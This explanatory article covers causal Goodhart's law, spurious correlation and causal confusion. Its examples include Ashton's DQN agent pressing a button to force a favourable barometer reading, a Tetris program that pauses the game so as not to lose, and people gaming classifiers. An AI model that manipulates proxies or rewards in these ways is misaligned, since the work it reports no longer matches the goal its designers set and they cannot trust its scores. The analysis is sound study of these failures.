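# Causal Goodhart, Spurious Correlation and Causal Confusion in Learned Policies

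## What is causal Goodhart, and can a learning agent fall into it?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Most people know it in Marilyn Strathern's later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law involves a goal, which is what somebody wants, and a proxy, which is the measured quantity they use in its place. For example, a school wants its pupils to learn and uses their test scores as the proxy.

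Causal Goodhart is the form of this failure in which someone intervenes on the proxy, or on the causal path that links it to the goal, and the intervention breaks the relation between the two. Several other failures in machine learning look similar. Some image classifiers rely on backgrounds, some policies trained by imitation treat the effects of an action as its causes, and some language models learn that judges give high marks to long answers. In each case, the system relies too heavily on a correlation it has learned. Whether these are cases of causal Goodhart depends on what the system does with the correlation.

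### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in December 2017 that people use the name "Goodhart's law" for at least four different mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) refined the division. A basketball coach who uses height to pick good players could run into all four.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting by the proxy also selects for the noise that separates it from the goal, so the tallest recruit will probably be good, but less good than his height alone would suggest. In extremal Goodhart, very high values of the proxy occur only under unusual conditions where the old relation no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. In causal Goodhart, the coach acts on the proxy directly, perhaps by putting the team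 in high-heeled shoes, which adds height without improving their play. In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the proxy for their own goals, as college players do when they add an inch to their reported height because they know scouts will read it.

Manheim and Garrabrant call the person using the proxy a regulator, who chooses among possible states of a system. In the simplest case, the regulator sets a threshold and accepts only states where the proxy exceeds it. This selection alone can lead to regressional and extremal failures. For example, if the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, a state with a very high proxy value probably has both a high goal value and a lot of noise. Causal Goodhart, by contrast, requires the regulator to intervene in the system.

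### Seeing and doing

Causal graphs make the difference between selecting and acting precise. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains that models built on such graphs predict the effects of interventions, as well as summarising which variables are correlated.

The standard example in philosophy is a barometer. In Woodward (2007), atmospheric pressure is a common cause of the barometer's reading and the arrival of a storm. Arrows run from pressure to both, and no arrow joins the reading and the storm, but the two still go together because both depend on the pressure. Papineau (1978) puts the intuition as a counterfactual, that the rain would have followed the drop in pressure even if the barometer had not fallen.

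Two probabilities that look alike come apart here. P(goal | proxy) is the probability of the goal among cases in which the proxy happens to have a certain value. P(goal | do(proxy)) is its probability when somebody sets the proxy to that value from outside. Setting a variable removes the arrows that lead into it, since its usual causes no longer decide its value. For a common cause X, with no other link between proxy and goal, the two work out as follows, summing over the values x that X can take:

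P(goal | proxy) = Σ P(goal | x) · P(x | proxy)

P(goal | do(proxy)) = Σ P(goal | x) · P(x)

Only the last factor differs. Someone who sees a high reading learns something about the pressure and revises P(x) to P(x | proxy), but someone who turns the needle by hand learns nothing about the pressure, so P(x) and the chance of a storm stay the same. If the proxy causes the goal and they share no common cause, the two probabilities agree and intervening on the proxy works. This is the intuition behind the theories surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, which treat causes as means of changing their effects.

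*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) considers a proxy M and a target V that correlate positively in some reference distribution. A policy with the highest expected M may still not have the highest expected V, because the correlation describes observed outcomes rather than the outcomes each policy would cause.

In 2017, Garrabrant defined causal Goodhart as the case where the correlation between proxy and goal is not causal, so intervening on the proxy may fail to affect the goal. Either the goal causes the proxy or a third factor causes both, and the regulator raises the proxy without affecting the goal. He gave two examples that he admitted were a little silly. One was eating caviar to become rich, and the other was staying away from the doctor because people who hear no bad news about their health tend to be healthy.

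He also gave a test that separates causal Goodhart from the other three kinds. Causal Goodhart goes away if one samples worlds in which the proxy is already high, instead of causing it to be high, while the other three remain. For example, caviar eaters picked at random are richer than average, so looking for people who already eat caviar is a reasonable way to find rich people. By this test, choosing among finished algorithms by their scores on test inputs cannot produce causal Goodhart, because the choice does not change how any of them performs, though it can easily produce regressional Goodhart.

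Some formal treatments of Goodhart's law leave out the causal kind because they define the law by selection. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sorts cases by how the expected value of the goal, given that the proxy exceeds some level m, changes as m rises. A barometer can do very well by this standard because high readings go with fine weather. Conditioning on high readings cannot reveal that moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather.

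Garrabrant could not think of a good example of causal Goodhart in AI. He wrote that most AI systems do not act in the kind of environment where it would be a problem, and that those that do can easily avoid it. That view was reasonable in 2017, when most deployed systems labelled or ranked things.

### Three ways to break the link

Manheim and Garrabrant widened the definition. In their version, the causal path between proxy and goal is indirect, and the regulator's intervention changes the relation between them. They distinguish three cases by where the regulator intervenes.

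In a shared cause intervention, the regulator acts on something that influences both the proxy and the goal. Their example is two tests whose scores correlate partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. A teacher then drills everyone in test-taking. Scores on both tests may rise, but one reason they correlated is gone, and any remaining correlation comes from other factors. This need not be bad, but it causes problems later if the school keeps using one score to judge the other.

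An intermediary intervention acts on a link in the causal chain from the goal to the proxy. For example, learning affects what a pupil writes in an exam, which affects the score. If the teacher dictates the answers, the score rises without any increase in learning and no longer carries any information about it.

Metric manipulation is the crudest case. The teacher simply changes the grades.

Dictating answers and altering grades both fit Garrabrant's earlier definition, because each raises the proxy while bypassing the goal. Drilling pupils in test-taking fits less well, because the goal may rise along with the proxy and only the correlation between them weakens. The broader definition also covers a regulator who understands the system perfectly, such as a wind-farm planner whose turbines slow the wind. Garrabrant's narrower definition is better for judging whether a learned policy has made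 an error, and metric manipulation is its clearest example.

A false belief about causes is not enough for causal Goodhart either, because causal Goodhart requires an intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who thinks the proxy causes the goal when a shared cause drives both. As long as the regulator only selects, the proxy remains valid. Someone who believes that barometers cause the weather, and who holds picnics only when the reading is high, will have mostly sunny picnics. Selection can still go wrong. Proxy and goal are uncorrelated for any fixed value of the shared cause, so the proxy stops predicting the goal if the selection rule happens to hold that cause constant. This failure involves no intervention, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it close to extremal Goodhart because the regulator has moved into a region where the old relation fails.

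### The dog and the barometer

In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, Ashton (2020) set out to build the missing AI example of causal Goodhart. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trial, error and reward. Ashton wanted to know whether standard reinforcement learning algorithms would make the mistake of manipulating a metric in a simple case.

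The learner plays a dog in Scotland that is about to go for a walk. Air pressure is either high or low, and it influences the weather in the next period. High pressure brings sun with probability 0.9, and low pressure brings rain with probability 0.9. The dog cannot observe the pressure directly, but it can see the current weather through the window and read a barometer that shows the true pressure nine times in ten. Pressing a button on the barometer makes the next reading high whatever the pressure.

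In each period the dog can wait, press the button, leave with a coat or leave without one. Waiting or pressing the button loses 1 point. A walk without a coat earns 8 points in sun and loses 8 in rain. A walk with a coat earns 4 in rain and loses 8 in sun. In the first experiment the pressure does not persist from one period to the next. Sun and rain are equally likely in each period, independent of earlier periods, so the view from the window is useless.

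After a natural high reading, the pressure is high with probability 0.9. The probability of sun, P(sun | high reading), is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and leaving without a coat earns 0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8 = 5.12 points on average. After a forced high reading, the pressure is still high with probability 0.5, so P(sun | do(high reading)) is 0.5 and leaving without a coat earns 0 points on average.

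Two of the dog's strategies amount to the two halves of Garrabrant's test. One is to sample: wait until the barometer shows a high reading of its own accord, and then leave without a coat. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, let V be the value of this strategy. Half the time the reading is already high and the dog collects 5.12. Half the time it is low, and the dog pays 1 point and starts again:

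V = ½ × 5.12 + ½ × (V − 1), so V = 4.12

The other strategy is to cause the reading. The dog always leaves without a coat, but it presses the button first if the barometer doesn't already show high. Half the time the barometer already shows high, and the dog earns 5.12. The other half of the time, the dog loses 1 point for the press and gains nothing from the walk, so the average is ½ × 5.12 − ½ × 1 = 2.06.

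Using the button makes the dog do worse here. A dog that never touched it, never waited, and put on a coat whenever the reading was low would average 3.48.

Ashton trained two well-known algorithms with default settings. DQN (deep Q-network) became famous for learning to play Atari games, and A2C (advantage actor-critic) adjusts a policy and an estimate of its value together. Ashton trained each ten times with the pressure hidden and, as a control, ten times with it visible.

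| Algorithm | Pressure | Strategy at the end of training | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | hidden | waits for a high reading (10 of 10) | 4.15 |
| DQN | hidden | presses the button if the reading is low (10 of 10) | 2.05 |
| A2C | visible | waits (7 of 10), or chooses the coat by the barometer (3 of 10) | 4.80 |
| DQN | visible | waits for high pressure (10 of 10) | 5.39 |

The results with hidden pressure match the calculated values almost exactly. A2C found the best strategy every time, and DQN pressed the button every time.

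In a second experiment, Ashton gave the pressure a 0.75 chance of staying the same from one period to the next. This makes pressing harmful. A low reading suggests that the pressure is low and will probably still be low after the press, so the sun comes out on only 34 percent of the walks that follow a press, and the pressing strategy is worth about 0.78. Eight of the ten DQN runs learned it anyway. The other two learned a variant that pressed unless the barometer and the view from the window agreed on fine weather, and the ten runs averaged 0.87. A2C averaged 3.58 with a sensible policy. It used the barometer to decide whether to take a coat, except that it waited a period when the reading was low and the sky was clear.

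So a learning agent can fall into causal Goodhart, at least in a toy problem. Garrabrant was right that the error is avoidable, since A2C avoided it. But Ashton did not need exotic settings to make DQN fail, and DQN still failed after 100,000 episodes of its own experience with the button.

The reward in this experiment was also correct, because the designer wanted the dog to have pleasant walks and rewarded it for them. The faulty proxy arose inside the learner, which came to value a high reading for its own sake.

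### Why did one algorithm press the button?

Ashton offers two related features of DQN as a tentative explanation. First, DQN stores past experience in a replay memory and learns from random batches of it, but the stored records omit the action that came before each observation. Good walks after naturally high readings therefore get mixed with disappointing walks after forced ones. Second, DQN is off-policy, meaning that it estimates the value of the best policy while following a different one, so it may credit policies that press the button with the value of policies that leave it alone. A2C, by contrast, is on-policy and learns only from what its current policy does.

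A simpler explanation is that the dog cannot tell a reading caused by its press from a natural one. The two states of the world are aliased, meaning they produce the same observation, and the dog has no memory of having just pressed. If so, the replay memory and the off-policy updates are at most contributing causes.

Ashton's own control runs support the simpler account. When the pressure was visible, DQN found the best strategy in all ten runs and did better than A2C, even though it still used replay memory and off-policy updates. Any harm from those two features therefore arises only when the observation leaves out something relevant.

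Aliasing cannot fully explain the failure, though, because A2C faced the same aliased barometer and did fine. The results probably differ because the two algorithms assign credit differently. Ashton used Stable-Baselines3's *DQN*, which its documentation describes as plain Q-learning without recurrent memory. Plain Q-learning values an action by adding the immediate reward to the estimated value of the next observation. A press that produces a high reading therefore gets credit for whatever value the learner has come to assign to high readings in general.

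The size of the error can be worked out. Suppose that the experience comes from a dog that acts at random, as DQN does at the start of training. Such a dog makes two decisions per episode on average. The opening reading is always natural, and the one further reading follows a wait or a press with equal chance. An average episode therefore contains 0.75 natural high readings and 0.5 forced ones, which makes three in five natural. Leaving without a coat on a high reading then appears to be worth 0.6 × 5.12, or about 3.07. The choices after a low reading look like this, again without discounting:

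| Choice after a low reading | True value | One-step estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave with a coat | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| Wait for a natural high reading | 3.12 | 1.57 |
| Press, then leave without a coat | −1.00 | 2.07 |

The worst choice gets the highest estimate, and better behaviour does not correct this either. If the dog stops pressing, every high reading in its new experience is natural, so the estimated value of a high reading returns to its full 5.12. One-step credit then gives a press a value of 4.12 and a wait 3.12, which makes the button look more attractive than before. With or without a replay memory, a one-step learner that cannot recognise a forced reading will always prefer pressing to waiting, as long as it values a high reading above a low one.

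A2C assigns credit differently. According to the documentation of Stable-Baselines3's *A2C*, by default it adds up the actual rewards from up to five steps, then uses an estimate for the rest. A dog that presses and then leaves finishes its episode in two steps, so the return for the press usually includes the actual reward from the walk that followed. A2C uses an estimate in place of that reward only when a five-step window ends between the press and the walk.

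Older work on hidden states supports the same conclusion. *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy* (Loch and Singh, 1998) disputed the common view that hidden states make algorithms such as Q-learning and Sarsa useless. The theoretical results behind that view cover only versions without eligibility traces, which are short-lived records used to credit earlier actions directly for later rewards. Loch and Singh ran Sarsa with long traces on four published problems with hidden states, and each time it found the best policy that used no memory, or a very good one. The theoretical results apply to Sarsa without traces even though it is on-policy, so being on-policy is unlikely to be what saved A2C.

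In *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) used this difference between methods to detect when the current observation is missing something relevant. One-step estimates assume that nothing relevant is missing, while averages of complete returns do not. They proved that the two kinds of estimate are equal when the assumption is true, and almost always differ across a broad class of problems where it is false. In the dog's case, the two estimates for the button would differ by roughly three points in the table above.

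Ashton's explanation still has some merit on one point. Under one-step credit, pressing always has a higher value than waiting, but whether it has a higher value than simply putting on a coat depends on the mixture of experience. Under random play, pressing is slightly ahead, at 2.07 to 1.84. If the dog presses after every low reading, only half of its high readings are natural, and the apparent value of a press falls to 1.56, below that of the coat. By these figures, DQN should have switched back and forth between the two, but it never did. A replay memory that retains early, random experience and keeps reusing it might explain this. The default memory holds a million steps, and the algorithm collects 50,000 of them before it starts learning.

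Two tests would help settle the matter. One would give DQN a record of its last action, and the other would let it learn from several steps of real reward. Both would keep the replay memory. Ashton says that adding past states and actions to the observation may solve the problem. Loch and Singh made a similar change in one of their mazes, where adding one previous observation raised the average reward per step from 0.024 to 0.112.

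A sceptic may object that if one extra piece of memory removes the failure, the experiment shows only that a badly specified learner does badly. Ashton anticipates this objection and argues that real problems almost certainly contain hidden variables, and that an action's effects can last so long that no fixed length of history is sure to cover them. His argument is sound, but his evidence comes from a single toy problem with small networks and default settings, so it does not show how often a capable learner with a memory would make the same mistake.

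The error can also come from a model that an agent learns for planning. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that can visit a forest and hug a bear. A hug earns 1 point half the time and loses 0.5 the other half, while running away earns nothing. Suppose the training data come from an agent that looked at the bear first and hugged only the friendly ones, so every recorded hug earned 1 point. A model that predicts reward from the sequence of actions alone will predict 1 point for "visit the forest, then hug", but an agent that commits to that plan in advance will average 0.25. The prediction is too high because a hug in the data was evidence that the bear was friendly, and deciding to hug in advance doesn't affect whether the bear is friendly.

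Rezende and colleagues trace the fault to a model that learned the probability of reward given the actions, when planning needs the probability given do(actions). Planning with the correct probability still does not produce the best behaviour. Hugging the bear without looking is correctly predicted to have an expected reward of 0.25, but an agent that looks at the bear before deciding gets an expected reward of 0.5.

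### Conditioning and manipulating

The agent that looks at the bear and the dog that puts on a coat when the barometer is low both condition their decisions on a correlate, something associated with the right answer that does not determine it. There is nothing wrong with this in itself. A coat policy based on the barometer is worth 3.48 points a walk even though the barometer does not cause the weather. The policy would go wrong if the association changed for some outside reason, such as somebody moving the barometer into a pressurised cabin.

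The dog that presses the button is manipulating a correlate, something associated with the goal that does not cause it. This fails even if the barometer works perfectly and nothing outside changes, because the dog's own action breaks the link between the correlate and the goal. Garrabrant's test distinguishes this error from that of the dog whose barometer has moved into the cabin. Sampling cases with a high reading fixes the first error but not the second.

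One error can lead to the other. DQN first overestimated the value of a high reading because it pooled natural readings with forced ones, which was a mistake in conditioning. It then pressed the button to obtain that reading. Many learned systems can make only the first error, because they receive an input and return a label that has no effect on the input.

Machine learning has three terms for mistakes of this kind. A spurious feature is an input that is associated with the target in the training data but not when the model is used. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on the training distribution and on similar tests but fails when conditions change. Causal confusion, also called causal misidentification, occurs when a learned model treats a correlate as a cause. For example, a driving policy might learn to brake in response to its own brake light. None of these definitions requires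 anyone to manipulate the correlate.

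## When is a classifier's shortcut a case of causal Goodhart?

An image classifier relies on features that correlate with the label, but it cannot change those features. Its shortcut therefore counts as causal Goodhart only if the term covers relying too heavily on a correlation without manipulating anything.

### How training comes to rely on the background

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waterbirds dataset, which was made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95 percent of the waterbirds appear against water and 95 percent of the landbirds against forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

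Given these proportions, waterbirds appear in about 23 percent of all training images, but in about 85 percent of those with a water background. A rule that uses only the background is right 95 percent of the time.

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts a network to reduce its average error over the pooled training data. Rare exceptions hardly affect that average. A network that mislabelled all 56 waterbirds on land would lose only 1.2 percentage points of training accuracy. The objective doesn't favour the bird over the background, so the network relies on whatever separates the classes most easily.

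Sagawa and colleagues tested their networks on images in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on water and on land. They reported average accuracy, weighted to match the training proportions, which estimates performance on new images with those proportions. They also reported worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the network classifies least accurately. The background rule would have an average accuracy of 95 percent and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

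| Training settings | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass over the data | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

After one pass over the data, the ordinary network behaved much like the background rule, although this doesn't show in its average accuracy of 93.8 percent. With longer training it labelled every training image correctly, including the exceptions, but it still mislabelled 40 percent of new images in its worst group. It had probably memorised many of the exceptions without learning much from them about birds.

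Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the error of the worst group instead of the average. It raised worst-group accuracy to as much as 86.0 percent with little loss of average accuracy, but it needs a group label for every training image, so someone has to suspect beforehand that the classifier will rely on the background. The gains can also be fragile. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group, and most of the existing methods it tested lost worst-group accuracy, including one that had done very well on the original data and fell by about 34.7 percent.

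### Shortcuts, then and now

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) argues that many failures of this kind are cases of the same problem. Networks failed to recognise cows on beaches because they had learned to look for grass. Another network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans but did badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and used the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

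Their toy example shows why such rules are hard to catch. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the locations, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout, where location works as well as shape, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. A rule based on shape would have passed both tests, but a network could not infer from the training data that people meant shape.

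They gave two reasons why networks tend to learn shortcuts. With the usual loss function, a network tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and the usual optimisation methods favour simple functions.

Current language models still show the pattern. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight of them on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, a popular benchmark for this task, crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, and their habits left clues, such as the frequent use of negation in contradictions. In ANLI, a harder benchmark, the writers had to fool strong models, which left less room for such clues.

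Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun and measured how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept. Models that answer directly and an older fine-tuned model kept 36 to 72 percent of that advantage on MNLI but only 14 to 29 percent on ANLI. Deleting the nouns lowered the accuracy of OLMo 3 32B, an open model, from 89 to roughly 73 percent on MNLI and from 62 to roughly 39 percent on ANLI, where guessing gives 33 percent.

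Models might do well on MNLI without nouns because they remember it from their training data, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also wrote 368 new items. With nouns deleted, all eight models did better on new items in MNLI's style than on items written to avoid its clues. When the researchers instead deleted function words such as "not", the advantage reversed. This is good evidence that the models rely on shortcuts rather than memory. Grok 4.7, the one model that reasons before answering, kept nearly as much of its performance on ANLI as on MNLI (38 and 43 percent), but that result comes from only 400 items per task.

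### Applying the sampling test

Under Garrabrant's test, a failure is causal Goodhart only if it goes away when one samples cases with a high value of the proxy instead of producing them. Suppose someone takes the Waterbirds classifier to a region where ducks live in flooded woodland and crows gather on the beach, and collects unedited photographs. Selecting the photographs with open water in the background does not help, because most of the birds in them are crows. The classifier fails although nobody has changed a background or moved a bird. On a strict reading, the failure is therefore a distribution shift and not causal Goodhart, because the classifier conditions on a correlate of bird type and the correlation differs between training and use.

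Waterbirds seems to count against this, because Sagawa and colleagues set the backgrounds themselves by pasting them in. In their test images, the background carries no information about the bird. With the training set's mix of birds, the probability of a waterbird given a water background would therefore be 23 percent, which is also P(waterbird | do(water background)). But they pasted the backgrounds only as a convenient way to create the shift, not to get more waterbirds, and the woodland ducks would create a shift without any pasting.

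Manheim and Garrabrant list prediction outside the range of the training data as a form of extremal Goodhart. Even that label fits only loosely here, because nobody who uses the bird classifier is selecting for water.

### The case for a broader reading

Training does, however, optimise accuracy on the training set. On a broader reading of causal Goodhart, the proxy is the score on a set of labelled images, the goal is the ability to recognise birds, and training itself breaks the link between them. A person who scored 97 percent on Waterbirds would almost certainly know a good deal about birds, but a network trained to raise that score may not.

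Geirhos and colleagues come close to this view. They write that a dataset is useful only while it remains "a good proxy for the ability one is actually interested in". They compare shortcut learning to a pupil who memorises a textbook and does well in a multiple-choice exam. Another of their examples is a program that learned to pause Tetris to avoid losing, which is more often cited as reward hacking (getting a high measured reward through behaviour the designer did not want).

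On the broader reading, there is a good case that shortcuts are a Goodhart failure, but a weaker one that they are a causal one. Training can be described as an intervention on a network's weights, but also as a search among possible networks, each of which already has some accuracy on the training images and some accuracy elsewhere. Under the second description, Garrabrant's remark about choosing among finished algorithms applies. The background rule scores 95 percent on the training distribution and fails on every exception, whether gradient descent found it or someone picked it at random, so sampling high-scoring rules would not remove the problem.

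Some shortcuts exist because the benchmark was a poor measure of the ability from the start, not because optimisation made it one. The clues in MNLI, for example, were there as soon as the crowd workers had finished writing.

The broader reading is useful because it directs attention to the people who chose the score and explains why pushing that score higher may not help. But it covers almost any gap between test results and ability, including simple overfitting, so it loses the distinction between observing and intervening. The strict reading keeps that distinction, which matters for remedies. A shortcut in a static classifier does no harm while conditions stay the same, and training data from more varied conditions may remove it. Manipulation, however, can break a classifier even when its training data matched the conditions of use perfectly. The strict reading can also encourage complacency,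 since a classifier that is free of causal Goodhart today may not be once people learn how it works.

### Good predictors that make useless levers

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two directions of prediction. The input is a cause of the target in causal prediction and an effect of it in anticausal prediction. Reading handwritten digits is anticausal, because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that anticausal prediction is everywhere in machine learning, though it may sound unnatural.

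The direction affects which relations stay stable. They assume that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect is independent of how often each value of the cause occurs. If X causes Y, P(Y | X) should then survive a change in the distribution of X. If Y causes X, it is P(X | Y) that should survive a change in how common each label is, while P(Y | X), which a classifier estimates, will generally change:

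P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y) / P(X)

Suppose it rains in 20 percent of a town's street photographs, and open umbrellas appear in 80 percent of the rainy ones and 5 percent of the dry ones. Then P(rain | umbrella) is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04), or 80 percent, so an umbrella is a good predictor of rain. In a drier town, where it rains in 2 percent of the photographs and people use umbrellas in the same way, the figure falls to about 25 percent. If somebody hands out open umbrellas to everyone in the first town, the probability of rain stays at 20 percent, because umbrellas do not cause rain.

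Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, make the same mistake about umbrellas. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects 124 misleading correlations and illustrates them with a person holding an umbrella in visible sunshine. OpenAI's o3 answered 85 percent of ordinary questions correctly but only 50 percent of those about synthetic images containing the misleading feature, where guessing would score 41 percent. The gap overstates how often such errors occur, because Yang and colleagues started with questions that another model, GPT-4o, had got wrong.

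For most images, a classifier cannot rely only on causes of the label. The shape of a duck's bill, for example, is an effect of the species. The bill is a better feature than the lake because it goes with the species in more places, but painting a bill onto a crow or putting the crow on a lake would not make it a duck. Avoiding shortcuts therefore does not protect a classifier from people who can change its inputs.

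### When people act on the inputs

Suppose a website pays for photographs of waterbirds and uses the classifier to check them. Contributors discover that adding a lake behind a pigeon earns the fee. A high score usually indicates a waterbird in photographs taken before anyone knew this, but not in photographs edited to get a high score. The failure now passes Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart, although the network's weights have not changed. A program that edits images to raise the score would have the same effect. A classifier that looked only at the bird would prevent this particular trick, but contributors could still get past it with a more convincing forgery.

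Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects respond to the decision rule. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) considers a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. An applicant with features x chooses the change a that maximises f(x + a) − c(a; x), the classifier's score after the change minus the cost of making the change. Some applicants will contribute more, which gives the company better engineers if contributing teaches people to program, but if skilled people just tend to contribute more, the applicants' contributions increase without their skill improving.

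Miller and colleagues define the improvement a classifier produces as the average true label after people respond to it minus the average before. They say the classifier encourages improvement if this value is positive and gaming otherwise. Improvement and gaming both raise the score, and the same records of past applicants can fit either causal explanation.

This kind of gaming has a causal mechanism, but it is adversarial because the applicants intervene while the company only selects. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after the story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them, and describe it as causal Goodhart by metric manipulation. It can happen without anyone being confused about causes. Ashton's dog lost points by pressing the button, but an applicant who pads a list of contributions may get exactly what she wants and leave the company worse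 off.

Miller and colleagues proved that any general method for designing a rule that encourages only improvement would also be a method for discovering causes. Suppose a procedure takes any set of data and costs, and returns either a classifier that produces improvement or a result that none exists. Take two variables with a direct causal link of unknown direction, such as contributions and skill. Make skill the label, and set the costs so that only contributions are worth changing. If contributions cause skill, the procedure will find a rule that works, provided that changing a cause can always raise its effect. If skill causes contributions, no rule can work, and the procedure will return that result. Running the procedure once for each link therefore gives the direction of every arrow in the causal graph.

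Observational data alone cannot determine these directions in general, so a successful method needs experiments or causal assumptions. Miller and colleagues stress that this does not make the problem computationally hard. A company could also still find a good rule by luck in a single case.

They also show that a classifier can encourage improvement even if it uses only an effect of the label. An exam score does not cause knowledge, yet pupils study for exams because, for most of them, studying is easier than cheating. Formally, X causes Y, Y causes Z, and the classifier uses only Z. People still improve if changing X and Z together is easier than changing Z alone. Whether a rule leads to gaming therefore depends on how hard each change is, as well as on the causal structure. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) cites an earlier result that people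 improve only if some way of improving is easier than every way of gaming, and argues that the design of the classifiers alone can encourage improvement in the long run even when this condition fails.

Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, worked out when a classifier should use causes alone. In their example, income affects whether an applicant repays a loan, while education predicts repayment only because both depend on social background, which the bank cannot observe. Suppose background affects repayment only within a limited range of incomes, and every applicant in that range can raise their income enough to leave it. A bank that looks only at income can then set a demanding threshold, and applicants will raise their incomes until they are certain to repay. Góis and colleagues proved that the bank's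 error falls to zero and stays there even if applicants become willing to make more effort. A bank that also rewards education encourages applicants to put effort into degrees that don't make them more likely to repay, and it approves loans that will fail.

Few real applicants can earn enough to remove all doubt that they will repay. Without the assumption that they can, a bank that ignores education loses information that predicts repayment. If its applicants never respond to the rule, the bank does better by using education, just as Ashton's dog did better by reading the barometer.

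## Why does an imitation policy act on the effects of its own actions?

When a policy drives a car, braking changes the camera's next images, whereas a classifier's label for one photograph has no effect on the next photograph it receives. This difference matters in behavioural cloning, where the designer records an expert at work, uses supervised learning to train a policy network to predict the expert's action from the expert's observation, and then lets the network choose the actions.

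*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One gets the view from the driver's seat, including a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other gets the same view with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on. The light is an effect of braking, so a car that brakes only when the light is on will not stop for a pedestrian.

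### How a good prediction becomes a bad policy

At time t, the expert observes X<sub>t</sub> and takes action A<sub>t</sub>. Some parts of the observation, such as a pedestrian in the road, cause the action. Others, such as the brake light, are nuisance variables, which are correlated with the action but do not cause it.

The brake light and the expert's next action are correlated because both depend on what happened a moment earlier. De Haan and colleagues write the previous observation and action as Z<sub>t</sub> = (X<sub>t−1</sub>, A<sub>t−1</sub>) and treat the pair as a confounder, meaning a common cause that makes two other variables correlate. If a pedestrian was in the road and the expert braked, the light is now on. The pedestrian is probably still there too, so the expert keeps braking. The light itself has no effect on the expert's next action.

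An invented example shows how strong the correlation can be. Suppose the expert brakes in 200 of every 1,000 video frames, in ten spells of 20 frames each, and the light shows whether the expert was braking one frame earlier. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on agrees with the expert in 98 percent of frames. It is wrong only in the first frame of each spell and the first frame after it. But if this policy takes over a moving car with the brake off, it will never brake.

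In these recordings, P(brake | light on) is 95 percent. If an experimenter switched the light on at random moments, the expert would ignore it, so P(brake | do(light on)) would be 20 percent. The 95 percent figure is correct as long as the expert drives. Once the clone drives, the light records the clone's last action and no longer shows what the expert would do. De Haan and colleagues therefore model the change of driver as an intervention on the observation. Unlike a policy that relies on the light, one that relies only on the causes of the expert's actions is robust to that intervention.

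### Adding the previous action

To test this, de Haan and colleagues gave cloned policies the expert's previous action, which should have been harmless information. They used MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In MountainCar and Hopper, the numerical input included the previous action, and a control version had random noise in its place. In the Atari games, they drew a digit for the previous action on the screen, and the control version left the screen unchanged.

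The paired networks had the same architecture and learned from the same demonstrations. With enough demonstrations, the control policies came close to the expert's reward. The policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely.

The most telling result is from Pong, where the network given the previous action had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations than the control network but earned less reward when it played. Anyone choosing between the two by held-out loss, the usual test, would have picked the one that played worse. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain this result, because it would have raised the held-out loss.

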